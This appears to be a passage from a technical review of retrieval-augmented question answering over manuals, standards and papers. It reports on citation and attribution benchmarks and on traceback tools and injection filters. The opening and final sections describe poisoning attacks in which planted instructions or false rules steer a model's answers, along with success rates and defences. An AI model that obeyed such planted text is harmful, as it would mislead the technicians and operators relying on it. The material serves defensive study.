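The user must also guess how many passages the tool should return. If an attacker plants one text and the tool returns five, at least three or four of those are harmless. With one planted instruction, TracLLM's precision was 0.24 even though its recall was 0.93. A firm that deleted all five passages would lose genuine pages of the manual. If the attacker plants more than five texts, the tool misses some. The TracLLM paper therefore removes the five passages, asks the question again and repeats the search if the wrong answer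 returns. With ten planted instructions, this took about two rounds on average and reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. RAGOrigin's clustering doesn't require the user to choose a number, but it depends on a clear gap between the scores of planted and genuine texts.

AttnTrace traces a closed model's answers by using an open model as a stand-in. In tests with three planted texts per question, it used Llama-3.1-8B to trace wrong answers by GPT-5. Recall was 0.92 for planted instructions on MuSiQue and 0.97 for planted false statements on Natural Questions, about the same as when it used Llama to trace Llama's own answers. Removing the traced passages lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5 on MuSiQue from 60% to zero.

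RAGOrigin also uses a small open model for two of its three measures, and changing which model it used made almost no difference. Even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters classified at least 97% of the texts correctly. These results suggest that a stand-in doesn't have to reason like the original model. In most of the tests, the planted text stated the wrong answer or told the model to give it, and almost any language model can connect such a text to the answer. An attack that relies on a calculation or specialist knowledge could be harder to trace, because a small stand-in might not follow the steps that led the larger model to its answer.

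## Answers drawn from manuals, standards and scientific papers

Many of the tests described above use questions that a single sentence from Wikipedia can answer. In a manual, a standard or a scientific paper, a number may be in a table, its unit in the column heading, and the condition for using it in another chapter. These documents also exist in many versions, and software often introduces errors when it converts them to text.

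### What makes these documents hard

A passage from a technical document may make little sense on its own. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for the ATLAS experiment, a particle detector at CERN. Of the assistant's sources, the experiment's wiki was the hardest to search, and the developers suspected that its long procedures, large tables and specialised terms were the cause. They had GPT-5 mini read each passage together with its whole document and write a short note on the passage's context. Storing this note with the passage substantially improved retrieval from the wiki.

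Units and conditions are easy to lose. Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS-RAG*, wrote test questions about the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US standard for road signs and markings. One question asks how long the taper that closes a 12-foot lane must be at 35 miles per hour:

L = W × S² / 60 = 12 × 35² / 60 = 245 feet

The formula works only with feet and miles per hour, and only at speeds of 40 miles per hour or less. If the same lane width is entered in metres and the same speed in kilometres per hour, the formula gives 193, but the correct length is about 75 metres. According to a second table, a taper that only shifts traffic sideways can be half as long. A model that retrieves only the formula gets none of this information.

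Extraction can also change the text. In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) found that a common PDF tool left hyphens from line breaks, put spaces inside words, and altered joined letters and quotation marks. In a table, extraction errors can change a value. If a manual prints a pressure limit as 16 with a superscript 1 for a footnote, the extracted text may read 161.

### One pressure limit in three places

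Suppose the P-40 manual gives its pressure limits like this:

- A table on page 48 lists 16 for the P-40, with "bar" in the column heading and a footnote mark beside the number.
- The footnote says that the limit is 10 above 60 °C.
- Section 1.3, on page 6, says that the manual's limits apply to cast-iron casings, and that a bronze casing may take only 80% of them.

A technician asks for the maximum pressure of a P-40 pump with a bronze casing when the water is at 75 °C. The correct answer is 80% of 10 bar, or 8 bar. A model that reads only some of the relevant passages will probably give a different figure.

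| Passages in the context | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Table | 16 bar |
| Table and section 1.3 | 12.8 bar |
| Table and footnote | 10 bar |
| All three | 8 bar |

All three wrong answers can come with citations that look right. If the assistant answers "16 bar, page 48", the technician will open page 48 and find 16 beside the P-40. An automatic judge given only the table will also accept the claim that the P-40's limit is 16 bar.

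No single passage supports the correct answer. A judge that reads all the cited passages together, as in ALCE, would pass "8 bar" only if the assistant cited all three, while a judge that checks each citation separately could reject every citation.

The footnote is also hard to retrieve because it mentions neither the pump nor pressure. If the search misses it, an influence score can't reveal the problem, because removing passages only tests the ones that were retrieved.

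### Near-identical versions

An assistant may also cite the right page of the wrong edition. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine learning library. Version 2.1 added a setting called "bias" to one of its components, so if someone asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the correct answer is that it doesn't exist. But an ordinary search ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the pages for later versions all discuss the setting. The model then reports a default value that is correct for those versions.

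VersionRAG labels every passage with its document and version. A language model identifies which version a question is about, and the software searches only that version. The software also compares successive versions in advance and stores a description of each change, so it can answer questions such as when a feature first appeared, even if no version contains the answer.

The researchers tested it on 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about amended UK laws. The results below come from a revised edition of the paper that uses 2026 models.

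| Model | Software, plain retrieval | Software, VersionRAG | Laws, plain retrieval | Laws, VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.8% | 89.4% | 24.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40.5% | 94.4% | 24.5% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 34.3% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 84.2% | 26.0% | 72.0% |

Most of the gain came from the version labels. With GPT-5.4 mini, filtering passages by label was enough to reach 85.5% on the software questions. The stored changes mattered mainly for questions about changes that no document describes, where accuracy fell from 86% to 59% without them. When the system lacked the stored changes and failed a question about a change, it gave a confident wrong answer about 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

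A firm that has lost old editions of a manual can expect less precise answers. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions, the system identified the exact version in which a change appeared in 19.6% of cases, down from 82.2%. It still placed the change between the correct two remaining versions in 85% of cases.

The method handles only one kind of variation, but a pump manual might differ by edition, model and country at once. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions, and a human check of 120 reference answers found two wrong. The study scored answers but not citations, so it doesn't show how often a model cites the wrong edition.

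### CiteVQA: right answers with the wrong evidence

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores an answer and its evidence together. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 41 pages. The PDFs come from seven fields, including industry, law, finance and research. The model reads the pages as images or as a PDF file, answers the question, and draws a box around each piece of evidence. Each box should contain a whole paragraph, table, figure or note.

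The researchers used ablation to identify crucial evidence. They covered one element at a time and marked it as crucial if a strong model could no longer answer the question. Tables make up 22% of the crucial elements, and figures make up 7%. The researchers discarded any question with no crucial element. This removed many questions whose answer appears in two places, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how systems handle duplicated facts.

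A language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scores the answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. It also scores from 0 to 5 how well the boxed evidence supports the answer. Recall is the share of crucial elements that the model found. A box counts as a match if

area of overlap / total area covered by the two boxes ≥ 0.5

If a torque table has ten equal rows and the model boxes only the correct one, its box scores 0.1 against a reference box around the whole table. This doesn't count as a match, even though a technician might prefer the smaller box.

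Under the main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), an answer passes if its own score is at least 4 and either its evidence score is at least 4 or its recall is at least 0.6. This is less strict than the name suggests when an answer needs several pieces of evidence. In the pressure example, citing only the table gives a recall of 0.33. Adding the footnote raises it to 0.67, so the answer "8 bar" could pass without citing section 1.3.

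The table shows eight of the 20 models that Ma and colleagues tested, with all scores out of 100. "Pages cited" is the share of crucial-evidence pages that the model cited.

| Model | Answer score | Pages cited | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 90.3 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
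| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 18.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answer about equally well, but GPT-5.4 passes the joint test more than three times as often. The quality of a model's answers is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. The comparison includes no Claude, Gemini 4 or GPT-6 models.

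In one case, GPT-5.4 correctly listed the hourly rates for a contract's optional years, starting at $170 for a technical lead, but it cited a different pricing table from the same contract, in which the first rate was $145. The model had presumably read the right table, but a reader who checked the citation would have thought the answer was wrong.

The researchers sorted the failures by cause. A right answer with evidence from the wrong page or the wrong element accounted for 34.8 to 51.7% of failures, depending on the model, while badly drawn boxes around the right element accounted for only 1 to 5%. GPT-5.4 failed on 41% of the questions. If wrong evidence accounts for a share of its failures within the reported range, it gave a right answer with wrong evidence on 14 to 21% of all questions, or about a fifth to a quarter of its right answers. The gap between the answer score and SAA can't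 be used to measure how often this happens, because the answer score is an average and not a share of correct answers.

Some of the difference between models may come from image size. Most open models can take less input than the GPT and Gemini models, so they received smaller page images. Halving the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B lowered its answer score only from 72.3 to 66.8, but lowered its SAA from 22.5 to 11.8.

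Software produced the questions, reference answers and evidence boxes. Experts who checked 200 examples rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 and the difficulty 2.97. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the documents, though other models may have seen these public PDFs in training.

### ResearchQA: quotations from scientific papers

ResearchQA has 6,211 questions about 494 open-access papers. Some need a single passage, some need evidence from at least two sections, and some contain a false premise, such as a question about the placebo group in a study that had none. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the questions and expected answers.

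The model has to support its claims with exact quotations, and a program searches for each one in the paper's extracted text. The program first corrects for common extraction damage. Imran and Solanky chose this over a search by meaning, which could accept an invented quotation on the right topic. They also measured how many of the required sections the model quoted, and had a Gemini model grade the answers from 1 to 5. Five of the eight models they tested scored as follows on a sample of 100 questions:

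| Model | Quotations found in the paper | Required sections quoted | False-premise questions passed | Factual accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 90.2% | 78.3% | 4.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% | 4.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 84.3% | 73.9% | 4.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0% | 63.6% | 47.8% | 4.75 |

The accuracy grades are almost identical, but the citation measures differ widely. Across all eight models, the program couldn't find 15 to 30% of the quotations. Some of these may be genuine, because several models read the PDF directly while the program searches text from an extraction tool. If the tool damaged a sentence too badly to repair, the program may miss a faithful quotation of it.

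Questions that needed several sections were the hardest. Depending on the model, answers quoted 54 to 96% of the required sections, and the program found 44 to 82% of the quotations in those answers.

The results for false premises depend heavily on the scoring rule. An early version of the rule accepted only quotations from a prepared list. When the researchers began accepting any genuine quotation from the paper, the same answers scored about 65 percentage points higher. The new rule may be too generous, since a model could accept the false premise and still pass if all its quotations were real. The published scores are all multiples of 1/23, so the sample probably contained 23 false-premise questions, and the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 differ by two answers.

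The benchmark avoids much of what makes papers difficult. None of its questions require reading a figure or a rendered table, and the selection favoured papers whose text was easy to extract. No independent expert has checked the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first overall, also wrote the questions, and a Gemini model graded the answers.

### GEMS-RAG: citations that must exist

GEMS-RAG is a system for answering questions about engineering standards. Azad and colleagues built it around the US traffic manual, which has 678 sections, 485 figures and 68 tables. Each passage keeps its part, chapter and section, along with its level of authority. The manual uses four levels:

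- A Standard is mandatory and typically uses "shall".
- Guidance is recommended and typically uses "should".
- An Option is permitted and typically uses "may".
- Support only gives information.

The software connects passages, figures, tables and traffic signs in a graph, a network of items joined by links. A link might record that a passage cites a table or that a figure shows a certain sign. If a question names a table, passages near it in the graph get a higher score:

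graph score = 1 / (1 + number of links between them)

A passage one link away gets a score of 0.5, and one three links away gets 0.25. The system adds this score to the results of a keyword search and a search by meaning, and somewhat favors mandatory rules over advice. A reranker then chooses the final passages. When a question seems to need a figure or table, the system also gives the model the relevant images.

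After the model writes its answer, the software looks up every cited section, figure and table in the graph and rejects any citation to an item that doesn't exist. Like Anthropic's citation feature, this check doesn't verify that the cited item supports the claim, so in the pressure example, a citation to the table alone would pass.

The researchers wrote 150 questions about the manual, including 30 that can't be answered from it. One is about sign sizes on a multi-lane road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour. Most regulatory signs there may be the smaller single-lane size, but a stop sign must still measure 36 by 36 inches. A complete answer must draw on both a section of text and a table, and include the exception.

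In July 2026, the researchers tested GEMS-RAG with 12 models, which scored between 85.1 and 88.1 out of 100. With the best one, Claude Fable 5, 80% of the answers were fully correct, complete, faithful to the evidence and properly cited. The share was 76% for answerable questions and 29 out of 30 for unanswerable ones, where the right response was to say that the manual doesn't specify the information. The main conclusion was usually right, and most of the lost points were for missing definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations.

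The researchers also compared GEMS-RAG with three other retrieval systems, using three language models. GEMS-RAG's share of answers with full marks was about 48 to 50 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The systems differ in many ways, so this doesn't show which part of GEMS-RAG produced the gain. Removing the reranker lowered Claude Fable 5's overall score by 4.7 points. Removing the bonus for sections named in the question lowered it by only 0.2, although the passages kept their section labels. The main table of these tests doesn't include a version without the graph.

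Retrieval placed at least one relevant passage in the top five for 87 to 88% of the questions, but more than half of the text passed to the model was irrelevant. The researchers call the evidence "sufficient" for 93.3% of questions, but their definition requires only one relevant passage, page or figure, so finding the pressure table without its footnote would be enough.

GPT-5.6 helped build the benchmark and graded the answers, with people checking its less confident decisions. Azad and colleagues say a second person who knows the manual should review a sample before anyone treats the individual grades as validated. The overall scores are also provisional, because the researchers have not yet measured whether repeated runs give the same results.

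### The ETSI study: following cross-references

Engineers reading a standard follow its cross-references, so a retrieval system might benefit from doing the same. Al Masoud, Arazzi and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Structural Complexity in Normative RAG with Graph-based approaches* (2026), using about 50 standards (roughly 3,000 pages) from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The standards cover electromagnetic compatibility, the requirement that radio equipment neither cause nor suffer harmful interference.

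The software uses each table of contents to find the sections and their numbers. Section 5.2.1 becomes a child of section 5.2, and a mention of another section or standard becomes a link to it. The software splits long sections into passages of up to 300 words but keeps tables whole. After an ordinary search, it can add the neighbours of each result, including its parent section and any sections it cites. It ranks these by their similarity to the question and their links to good results, and lowers the rank of sections linked to almost everything.

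Keeping the section structure, rather than cutting the text into equal blocks, improved precision and ranked the right passage higher. Combining keyword search with search by meaning did the same. Neither found more of the relevant text overall. Following links to add neighbouring sections didn't help, but making the vectors of linked sections slightly more alike helped find a little more relevant text.

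The test had little chance of showing a benefit from cross-references, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each question from a single block of text and quoted the words that answered it. A retriever could therefore find the full answer in one place, and any section it added from a cross-reference would probably be unnecessary. This process could have produced the technician's question about the bronze pump only if the table, footnote and scope were all in the same block. Al Masoud and colleagues call for tests with questions that connect distant passages.

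Filtering also made the questions easier. The researchers kept just over 800 of the 1,000 generated questions, dropping those whose quoted evidence was missing from at least one of the search indexes they compared. This made the comparison between retrieval methods fair, but it excluded cases in which extraction had lost the answer.

### What the main tools have been tried on

The table summarises the material used in the tests of influence, traceback and injection tools described in earlier sections. It also includes a test from *CrackedPDFs*, which ran Prompt Guard on generated one-page PDFs such as memos, forms, notices and invoices.

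| Tool | Purpose | Test material | Closest to a technical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Influence | General questions and summaries, cybersecurity texts | Long documents with tables and charts |
| AttriBoT | Influence | General questions, cybersecurity texts | Cybersecurity texts |
| MIRAGE | Influence | Short questions in five languages, longer answers | None |
| AT2 | Influence and traceback | Wikipedia, stories, meeting transcripts, web pages | None |
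| ARC-JSD | Influence | Wikipedia | None |
| TracLLM | Traceback | Wikipedia, stories, web pages, a Reddit discussion | None |
| AttnTrace | Traceback | Wikipedia, stories, meeting transcripts, web pages | One research paper |
| RAGOrigin | Traceback | Wikipedia | None |
| RAGCharacter | Traceback | Wikipedia, web pages | None |
| Prompt Guard | Injection filter | Tool records, emails, CVs, code, one-page PDFs | Contracts and generated research papers |
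| PIGuard | Injection filter | Tool records, emails | Software documentation, for false alarms only |
| DataSentinel, Attention Tracker | Injection filters | Wikipedia, emails, CVs, code | Generated research papers |
| CaMeL, FIDES, CausalArmor, AttriGuard, AgentSentry | Control of actions | Simulated office and banking tasks | None |

No published study appears to have tested any of these tools on equipment manuals or engineering standards. CiteVQA, GEMS-RAG and the ETSI study use technical documents, but none of them plants text in those documents or measures which passages influenced an answer. It is therefore unknown how accurately a traceback tool would find one false row in a torque table, or how many of a manual's ordinary instructions a filter would wrongly flag as attacks.

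The closest test of an attack on technical rules is *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), which studies systems that retrieve rules for missions involving physical machines. The attacker plants false rules written to rank highly for any kind of question an operator might ask, without knowing the exact wording. The study counts an attack as successful if a false rule reaches the context, so it does not measure whether the model follows that rule over the genuine ones.

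Many attack studies also use documents so short that the software never has to split them, as *Confundo* (2026) points out. In a long manual, a split might separate a planted statement from the words that help the search find it. The same paper reports that even slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness.

*IntraGuard* (2026) proposes that conferences hide instructions in submitted papers to stop reviewers from handing their work to chatbots. It similarly argues that earlier methods of hiding text work less well in research papers than in short documents such as CVs, because extraction is more likely to dilute the hidden text and the model may give it less weight. It studies peer review, where the model reads a whole paper rather than a few passages retrieved to answer a question.
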